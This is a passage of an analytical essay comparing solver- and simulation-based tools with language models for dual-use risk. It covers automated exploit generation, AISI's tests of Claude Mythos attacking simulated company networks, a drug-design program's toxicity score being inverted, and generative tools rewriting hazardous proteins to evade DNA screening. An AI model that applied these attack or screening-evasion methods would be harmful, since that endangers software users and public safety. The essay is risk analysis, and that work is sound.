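when a crash squeezes it by d centimetres, and nobody knows a or b. In the only test so far, the force was 20 kN at 10 cm. The values a = 2 and b = 0 fit this result, but so do a = 1 and b = 0.1. At 20 cm, a = 2 and b = 0 predict 40 kN, while a = 1 and b = 0.1 predict 60 kN. A faster computer would give both predictions sooner, but the engineer still wouldn't know which to believe. One more test, at 20 cm, would settle the matter. The difficulty is a practical one. In 1999 the engineer Paul DuBois named the lack of suitable models for materials such as plastics and foams as a major obstacle to predicting crashes.

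### Which nuclear programmes gain from faster computers

Weapons designers face the same problem with materials under conditions that are much harder to reproduce. In June 1998 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's weapons laboratories, completed a study of how other countries could use high-performance computers in their nuclear programmes. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, the study found that the benefit of faster computers depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the availability of relevant, high-quality test data.

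The department expected the greatest potential effect in China, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could perhaps make better use of such computers than before, because both had gathered data from underground tests that May. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, though simulation could make it more confident that its existing weapons would work. A country just starting a nuclear programme could probably produce only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

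Programmes with a moderate amount of experience therefore gain the most from simulation, because they have enough data to check their models and are attempting designs they haven't fully tested. A beginner lacks the data that would make a powerful simulation trustworthy, and doesn't need one for a simple design. A very experienced programme already knows much of what it could learn from a simulation.

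Experienced programmes also use simulation to maintain their weapons after they stop testing. Webster and Nicholas, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, report that the United States carried out its 1,054th and most recent nuclear test in September 1992. The moratorium led to a revolution in high-performance computing, because the laboratories had to maintain the weapons without exploding them. They could draw on the records of more than a thousand explosions. Simulation helped the United States keep its arsenal, but it also made it easier to go without tests.

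Later events fit the department's view that computing is not the beginner's main obstacle. The computers in GAO's review performed between 2 and 7 billion operations a second, and an ordinary phone is now much faster. Only one more country, North Korea, has acquired nuclear weapons since 1998. If a lack of computing power had been holding other countries back, cheap computers should have led to more. This evidence is not conclusive, because treaties, sanctions and political choices explain much of why so few countries have acquired the weapons.

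### Choke point or enabling technology

The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about how far the same reasoning applies to other weapons. Commerce, which had recently relaxed the export limits on fast computers, told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. It believed that many military calculations ran satisfactorily on ordinary machines that nobody could control, and that access to fast computers would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. Defense had classed high-performance computing as an "enabling technology" for modern warfare and for weapons of mass destruction. It said such computing lowered the cost of deploying American weapons systems and made complex ones more effective.

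These positions are more compatible than they sound. A technology is a choke point if a project can't go ahead without it and has no easy substitute. It is enabling if it makes the project faster, cheaper or better. Fast computers could be enabling for a missile programme without being a choke point, just as power tools help a builder who could manage with hand tools. The dispute mattered because a government that controls only choke points would leave many useful technologies uncontrolled. GAO pointed out that US law had no choke-point standard for reviewing exports to sensitive users.

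Neither the Commerce Department nor the Defense Department had strong evidence about foreign programmes. When GAO asked Commerce for its research, it cited one Stanford University study from 1995. Defense's examples came from the United States, which had plenty of experts and test data. Officials had no information on how specific countries would use fast computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons.

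Goodman, Wolcott and Homer argued in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls on computers make sense only if an important military problem requires fast computing, a country of concern has the expertise to pursue that problem, and the computers can in practice be kept from it. They found many military uses but had increasing difficulty finding any that strongly met all three conditions. The Chinese groups in the Post's later findings clearly had the expertise the second condition requires. The findings also cast doubt on the third condition for software, which is even easier to copy and resell than a large computer.

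### States and individuals

The organisations that gained from simulators in all these cases already had substantial resources. The Chinese groups had trained engineers and wind tunnels, and the Russian factories had production lines. Simulation made their work faster and cheaper, and perhaps allowed designs they could not otherwise have completed. The expected harm therefore comes from a few users, each of whom could do very great harm by succeeding. Even a modest improvement in a missile could affect millions of people if the missile is used in a war.

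An individual gains much less from simulation than a team does, because simulation mainly replaces a share of the tests that a team would otherwise run, and an individual would not be running any. Someone working alone would also have to do all the specification work and then build the weapon. A language model could help with the specification, but it would not provide a wind tunnel, restricted materials or the results of secret tests.

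The danger therefore comes mainly from deliberate use by states and their suppliers. Whether this is misuse depends partly on who is judging. A government that designs missiles regards the work as national defence, and the United States funds similar work at home. Zona and Metacomp had themselves received $31.6 million and $13.9 million respectively from a Pentagon programme for small businesses. Proponents of the equal-treatment argument are right to take this danger seriously, but the record of simulators offers little evidence about tools that might help many untrained people.

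## Finding software flaws: solvers and language models on the same task

Simulators and language models are hard to compare because they seldom do the same job. But solvers and language models can both search software for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is an input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers had automated much of the search for vulnerabilities years before language models could write useful code.

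### Symbolic execution in four lines

The main solver-based method is symbolic execution. Suppose a coach company splits a £120 hire charge among the passengers who pay. Twelve staff travel free, and the program only handles groups of more than 10 people:

```
1  read n
2  d = n - 12
3  if n > 10:
4      print 120 / d
```

Line 4 crashes if d is zero, because a computer can't divide a whole number by zero. A tester who tried numbers at random would probably never find the crash, because if n can be any 32-bit number, only one value in about 4.3 billion causes it.

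A symbolic execution tool runs the program with n as an unknown. After line 2 it records d as "n − 12". Line 3 splits the run into two paths, one with n > 10 and one with n ≤ 10, and the second ends there. On the first path the tool reaches the division, adds the condition under which it would fail, and asks an SMT solver for a value of n that meets both conditions:

n > 10 and n − 12 = 0.

The solver returns n = 12. If line 3 required n > 20, the solver would report no solution, which would prove that line 4 never divides by zero. An attacker hoping for a number and a defender hoping for no solution ask the solver the same question.

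The method works well when a program has many possible inputs but few paths. Molnar's *Whitebox Fuzzing* gives the example of a program that compares each of the first four characters of its input with the letters of "bad!". There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs but only 16 paths, since each comparison either succeeds or fails. But each further comparison doubles the number of paths, so 30 comparisons give more than a billion. A loop is worse, because it can run a different number of times for each input. The method also stalls when the solver does, for example on a cryptographic check of a scrambled password. The tool needs a description of everything outside the program that affects it, including files and network traffic.

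### Solver-based tools before language models

Microsoft reduced the number of paths by starting from real inputs. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) describes a tool called SAGE that records an ordinary run of a program, collects the conditions along its path, reverses them one at a time and uses a solver to find inputs that fit. If the coach program's first run has 5 passengers, the tool records n ≤ 10 and reverses it to n > 10. The solver might then return 11, which reaches the division, and one more query gives 12. The run with 11 passengers also charges each passenger −£120, which the tool would miss for the same reason that the solver accepted a negative thickness for the bracket.

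Windows and Office read hundreds of file formats, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the code that reads any of them. *SAGE* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2012) reports that hackers looked for these flaws by inspecting compiled code or by feeding programs randomly altered files, and that Microsoft wanted to find the flaws first. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013) reports that Microsoft ran its SAGE tool on hundreds of large Windows applications between 2007 and 2012, using more than 400 machine-years of computing. SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7.

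SAGE found inputs that triggered flaws. In *AEG*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) at Carnegie Mellon University described a tool that also writes exploits. It builds a formula requiring that an input trigger a flaw and that an attacker take control of the program as a result. Any input that satisfies the formula is an exploit. To limit the number of paths it explores, the tool excludes large groups of inputs that are unlikely to lead to an exploit. KLEE, an existing symbolic execution tool, found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited.

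AEG produced 16 exploits across 14 open-source projects, two of them for flaws that nobody had reported before. It took less than a second on one program of about 3,400 lines. But it needed the program's source code and did not try to bypass common defences such as random placement of data in memory. Avgerinos and colleagues still concluded that people had been wrong to think untrained attackers would struggle to find new vulnerabilities. A sceptic signing as dave replied on a public mailing list that such a claim needed "something other than just optimism" behind it. The objection was fair, because the researchers had not tested the tool with untrained attackers.

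The same group's next system, Mayhem, no longer needed source code. It worked on compiled programs and supplied a working exploit with every bug it reported, according to *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012). In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that found, exploited and repaired flaws. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) lists Mayhem among the winning systems. ForAllSecure, the company that grew out of the research, had spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem for the contest, according to its *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*.

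Large, well-defended programs remained difficult. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan describes an approach he developed in 2009 that also used an SMT solver to generate exploits. He writes that it works on some devices with few protections, but that scaling this kind of analysis to a web browser is still something of an open problem.

Automated attack capability therefore existed well before language models, and a military agency paid to improve it. Governments did not restrict the solvers that made it possible. Some introduced export rules for intrusion software, but those rules cover software made for that purpose, not general solvers. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Supporters of equal treatment can fairly call this inconsistent.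 But a solver was only one part of a system like Mayhem, and specialists had to spend years building the rest. Leaving solvers unrestricted was a small risk as long as few people could build such systems.

### DARPA's second contest

DARPA held the final of a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, including flaws the organisers had inserted. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 inserted flaws, of which they repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted, and submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average.

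DARPA originally counted 70 inserted flaws, which gave a success rate of 77%, the same figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for an AI agent in a competition. The corrected rate is 86%. It combines the findings of all seven systems, so it would overstate the ability of any one.

The contest can't show whether language models are better than solvers at finding software flaws, because the teams combined language models with older methods. DARPA's programme manager told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had used language models alongside traditional static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which examines it as it runs. The spending also suggests a combined effort, since DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models.

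DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be demonstrating a flaw, repairing it or assessing a bug report, and several teams could succeed at the same one. Dividing the total cost by the 72 different flaws gives a better estimate of the cost per flaw, about $5,000, but this includes the cost of repairs and of seven teams searching the same code. A single team would presumably have spent less per flaw.

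### Mythos and its successors

By 2026, language models could do much more of this work themselves. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In one of two kinds of test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the model try to break into deliberately flawed systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

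The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished this simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI explains that some observers thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from a weaker, early version.

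The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and could set off alarms without consequences. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. But the tests may understate what the model can do, since its results were still improving when it reached the spending limit.

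AISI also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

Evidence from real software supports the same conclusion. Language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic has also been scanning widely used open-source projects with its models. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966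 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

This does not mean that 94% of all the candidates are useful discoveries, because the reviewers may have checked an unusual sample. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also notes that the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers, the people who look after a project, decided not to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service as vulnerabilities. The other 15, which they did not reject, were in a program that many people had already examined.

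### Comparing the tools

Solvers and language models differ less than one might expect in how much their users need to know. AEG's user had to compile a program in two forms and then run a single command. AEG's makers had already specified what counts as a flaw and what counts as an exploit, and had modelled about 70 of the requests that programs make to an operating system. A language model picks up much of this knowledge in training, so nobody has to build a new system for each kind of flaw. This probably makes it more helpful to novices, but none of these tests compared novices using the two kinds of tool. AISI's specialists set up its tests and told the model to attack, so the results measure what the model can do, not how much it helps an untrained person.

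Language models can search a wider range of software than solvers can. AEG handled two kinds of flaw in programs whose source code was available. Anthropic has disclosed flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some did not involve a crash. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects that found, among other issues, protections that had silently stopped working. A solver can find such a fault only if somebody first states what the protection should do, but a language model can often work that out from the code and its documentation.

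These figures come from different programs, years and definitions of success, so they can't be used to calculate how much better one tool is than the other. The figures for computing time and money don't allow that comparison either, because Microsoft's 400 machine-years covered testing across hundreds of applications and DARPA's $5,000 per flaw covers solvers and language models together. Neither figure includes the time people spend checking the reports. Anthropic's staff had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October 2026 but had reviewed only about 6,000, and they called human checking their bottleneck.

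The tools differ most in what they can do after finding a flaw. AEG stopped after producing a working exploit for one program. Mythos Preview could use one success to decide on its next step, and sometimes continued through a whole network. AISI measured this directly, but we can only infer from how solver-based tools work that they cannot do the same. The inference is safe for AEG, which has no procedure for moving to a second machine. The systems in DARPA's 2016 contest could attack and defend without human help, but their makers had programmed them for that contest. A language model agent can adapt to a network that its maker has never seen. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

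A tool that finds flaws adds to expected harm mainly by raising the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. A tool that also carries out the later steps can increase the number of attempts, because a skilled attacker no longer has to spend hours on each one. Going by AISI's simulation, a successful run could save roughly 20 hours of labour. A solver would save some of that time, but the attacker would still have to do most of the other steps.

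### Proofs for defenders

Defenders can use either tool to show that a flaw doesn't exist. Engineers and researchers, including some from Amazon, have used verification tools to prove thousands of properties of the Rust programming language's standard library. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* notes that operating systems, browsers and cryptographic software depend on the library, so a proof about one function can benefit many programs.

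Solvers have trouble with proofs about large inputs. For a 64-megabyte file, a direct translation would need more than 500 million true/false variables for the input alone. A mathematical proof can avoid this by showing that whenever one pass through a loop is safe, the next is safe too, which covers a file of any length. But writing such proofs for real software used to take experts years.

Language models have made the work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. A separate program checks every step, so users don't have to trust the model's reasoning.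 The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The guarantees cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude proved these programs finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, but most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the security companies Zellic and V12 have since produced a proof for a complete x86 program by combining language models with expert guidance.

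A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Suppose a programmer repairs the coach program by skipping the division when d is zero. Claude could then prove that the program never crashes, but it would still charge a group of 11 −£120 each. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Language models spare people from writing a specification when they search for flaws, but a defender who wants a guarantee still has to do some of that work.

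### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A defender has to repair a flaw after finding it, while an attacker can use it straight away. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the defender repairs 15 of them, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But if a better tool also raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 30%, the chance of finding at least one of the remaining five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, which is almost as high as before the repairs.

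Repairs have been slow. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 findings by 2 November 2026 and listed 217 as fixed in its public ledger. At the end of the month EconoTimes reported 629 patched, about 12% of the disclosed findings. VulnCheck calculates that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September and recorded only 15 more fixes. Some of the apparent delay may reflect incomplete records, since a project can repair a flaw without telling anyone. Even a published repair doesn't protect users until they install it.

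Attackers do not yet seem to have exploited these flaws much. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two. Such evidence usually appears late, however, and covers only the attacks that somebody detects. Anthropic expects less time for repairs in future, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period before it publishes flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaws.

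Solvers probably favoured defenders. Microsoft could search its programs for flaws before releasing them, and it had far more computing power than most attackers, who would also have had to build a tool like SAGE. Language models also let large companies search their programs before release, and they let small projects run searches and produce proofs that they never had the resources for. But attackers no longer have to build a tool either, and volunteer maintainers may not be able to keep up with the reports of flaws.

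The balance therefore depends on who gets a capable model first and what they do before others catch up. Anthropic initially gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. This head start helps defenders only if they can fix their software, and get users to install the fixes, before attackers have a comparable model.

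## Chemistry and biology: physics-based modelling and learned models

Someone who designs a molecule has to make it in a laboratory to learn whether it works, whereas a software flaw can be tested on a computer, often within seconds. But chemists and biologists do much of their design work on computers, and learned models have taken over some tasks that physics-based programs did for decades, so we can compare the two kinds of tool on similar work.

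### How the older programs judge a molecule

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. A docking program estimates how well a molecule fits the pocket by trying it in many positions and scoring each one, with lower scores being better. Suppose a simple program subtracts 2 points for each hydrogen bond (a weak attraction between certain atoms), subtracts 0.1 for each other close contact, and adds 5 for each pair of atoms that overlap. A position with three bonds, 20 contacts and one overlap scores −6 − 2 + 5 = −3. A position with two bonds, 25 contacts and no overlap scores −4 − 2.5 = −6.5, so it ranks higher. The program can score millions of molecules this way and list the best, but it needs the protein's three-dimensional shape.

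Docking programs usually treat the protein as rigid or nearly so. Molecular dynamics programs simulate its motion, much as DYNA3D does for a structure, but they track atoms instead of the joints of a mesh. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each time step typically lasts two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millionth of a second takes 500 million steps. Many proteins take far longer than that to change shape.

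Rosetta, a package that began at the University of Washington, can design new proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. Given a desired shape, Rosetta swaps amino acids at random and recalculates the energy, because proteins tend to fold into shapes with low energy. It keeps any swap that lowers the energy and some that raise it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Under the usual rule, a rise of one unit has a 37% chance of acceptance (e⁻¹) and a rise of three units 5% (e⁻³). In 2003 Rosetta's developers used it to design a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature.

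Docking programs and Rosetta are not purely physics-based, because their developers adjusted the weights in their scoring functions to match measured structures and binding strengths. The developers fitted perhaps a few dozen numbers, whereas a large learned model has millions or billions of fitted parameters.

### What learned models do differently

Learned models rely on patterns in data, whereas the older programs calculate energies. Some learned models predict a property, such as toxicity. Chemists supply thousands of molecules with their measured values, and the model learns which structural features go with which values. Others propose designs. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids in natural proteins, and can then write new sequences. RFdiffusion, which designs protein shapes, learned to remove random noise that its developers had added to known structures,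 so it can start from pure noise and produce a plausible new shape.

In 2022 Justas Dauparas and colleagues, also at the University of Washington, compared Rosetta with the learned model ProteinMPNN. They gave both programs the shapes of natural proteins and asked for sequences that would fold into them. ProteinMPNN's sequences matched the natural ones at 52% of positions and Rosetta's at 33%. For a protein of 100 amino acids, ProteinMPNN took about a second and Rosetta more than four minutes. At those speeds, 10,000 designs of this length would take one processor a few hours with ProteinMPNN and a month with Rosetta.

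Laboratory tests support the learned models too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of these tests. The model ProGen generated enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones, although some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with a natural protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times more strongly than designs from earlier methods, some of which also used machine learning.

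Learned models need a great deal of data. Evo 2, a model that predicts and writes DNA, learned from about nine trillion DNA letters. Learned models tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike any that chemists have made, while the equations of physics still apply to them. Physics-based and learned models both do badly when a property has neither a usable equation nor many measurements.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

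The best-known demonstration of misuse in chemistry began as a thought experiment for a Swiss government laboratory's conference. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when a drug-discovery company tested how its own software could be used for harm.

The software pairs a generator, which proposes molecules, with models that score them, and the scores guide the next proposals. A drug designer rewards useful effects and penalises toxicity. Suppose molecule A has a predicted usefulness of 8 and a toxicity of 1, and molecule B has 6 and 9. If the score is usefulness minus toxicity, A gets 7 and B gets −3. If somebody changes the minus to a plus, A gets 9 and B gets 15, and the program looks for more molecules like B. Urbina and colleagues made this kind of change, and in under six hours the program listed about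 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new compounds. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team used open data and a 2015 Mac.

The researchers made none of the molecules. The toxicity figures were a model's predictions, and some were probably wrong, especially for compounds unlike those in the training data. Nobody can learn from a list of molecules how to make a substance, whether it is stable, or how to get the ingredients. The operators were specialists using software they had built and used for years, so the demonstration is little evidence of what novices could do.

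Older methods could probably also have produced a list of toxic molecules, but a cruder one. Older programs can generate molecules by joining fragments, and docking programs can rank them by how well they fit a protein. But toxicity depends on how the whole body absorbs a substance, breaks it down and reacts to it, and no docking score covers all that. Chemists have predicted such effects since the 1960s with formulas fitted to measurements, which is already a simple form of machine learning. Urbina and colleagues did not test the older methods, so nobody can say how much the newer model added. It may have added little actual danger, since a state that wants chemical weapons already has known ones to choose from.

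Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gives another reason to worry more about biology than chemistry. Unlike a chemical weapon, which harms only the people exposed to it, an infection can spread from one person to another.

### Redesigned proteins and DNA screening

To turn a protein design into a physical molecule, a biologist usually orders DNA that encodes it. Many companies that make DNA first use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned design tools could defeat this check. They used the tools to rewrite the sequences of hazardous proteins in ways meant to preserve their function.

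The team generated more than 75,000 variants, and the screening programs did not catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers then worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to repair the programs, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The variants were only computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked as proteins.

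Rosetta can also write new sequences for an existing shape, so this weakness in screening didn't depend on machine learning. Learned tools made it more serious because they work faster and, judging by ProteinMPNN, produce more natural sequences. The episode shows that defenders can respond quickly when researchers tell them about a problem before publishing it. According to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, it will be harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. A program can't detect those by comparing them with known proteins.

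### Genomes written by a model

Unlike a protein, which usually does one job, a genome has to make many parts work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, first released in 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, with a small, well-studied phage as the template. Drug Target Review notes that they combined the models with other computational methods and laboratory screening. Sixteen of the designed phages worked. One used a packaging protein from a distant branch of the phage family tree, which suggests that the models did more than make small changes to the template.

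Docking and molecular dynamics can't do this job, because they model only one molecule or a few, and no known equation predicts whether a whole genome will produce a working virus. Another possible baseline is random mutation: a biologist could make random changes to the same genome and see how many of the results survive. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on early versions of papers, complained that the first version had no explicit baselines, which made it hard to tell what the models had contributed.

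These phages are a long way from a new human disease. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers found viable phage genomes from Evo 2 were similar to known ones. A dangerous virus would also need several other traits, such as the ability to spread between people. No published study has yet shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

### How many design tools are dangerous

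Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading ones in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that the researchers rated 13 "red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "amber", meaning in need of case-by-case assessment. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers had apparently not kept the riskier tools more private. RAND is developing a successor to the analysis that will track new tools continuously.

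The index rates only AI-enabled tools. It can help a government decide which of them need attention, but it can't show that they are more dangerous than unrated tools such as Rosetta or a docking program. It also rates what a tool could do, not what a particular user would achieve with it.

### Trials with novices and experts

Most research on what users can achieve with these tools has studied language models. By early 2025, these models did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. These tests did not establish whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work.

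*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models without their usual safety classifiers. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

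The trial could easily have missed an effect, even though this result shows no sign of uplift. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling. People with language models did tend to get further. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the language-model group than of the internet group reached the stage. More of them also kept cells alive and growing (69% against 55%), though chance could explain that difference.

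The results were very different when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked under one of the two conditions. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without language models on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not making the best use of them.

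Planning trials fall between these two. The Amazon trial described earlier did not confirm material uplift for chemical or biological plans. An earlier OpenAI study with 100 participants, described by Chan and colleagues, found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic found a larger effect for people with doctorates in biology. In a 2026 trial with 33 participants, those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable.

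Researchers know less about how much language models help experts in the laboratory. This gap matters because a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and already knows how to carry out its better suggestions. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilot studies with experts, and adds that nobody yet knows whether controlled trials overestimate or underestimate how much models help outside the trials.

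### Tacit skill, materials and equipment

The usual objection to worrying about language models is that lack of information was never the main barrier. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people acquire it through practice and find it hard to put into words. A protocol may include the instruction to mix gently, but people learn how gently only through experience. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, which a language model can't provide.

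The trials give this objection some support. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show physical technique. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on changes to real laboratory protocols, found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that required an expert's sense of the best approach. Hong and colleagues also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain.

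Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the objection combines skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to harm may not require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian extremist who completed complex chemical work to build a bomb. Chemistry and virology require different skills, though, so his success shows only that some determined people can teach themselves difficult practical work.

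*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers more direct evidence. It re-examines the 2025 laboratory trial using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before they did any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical work was 41%.

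That figure may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it weakens the case that a lack of practical skill held participants back, and better models can correct bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and cope better with badly worded questions.

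Newer models still have trouble with whole projects. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test from October, found that the best models could handle many individual steps of a common type of DNA work but did not reliably combine them into a complete plan. Of 142 plans that passed automatic checks, 34 failed a closer review. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only somebody who already knew what the experiment required could see the mistakes.

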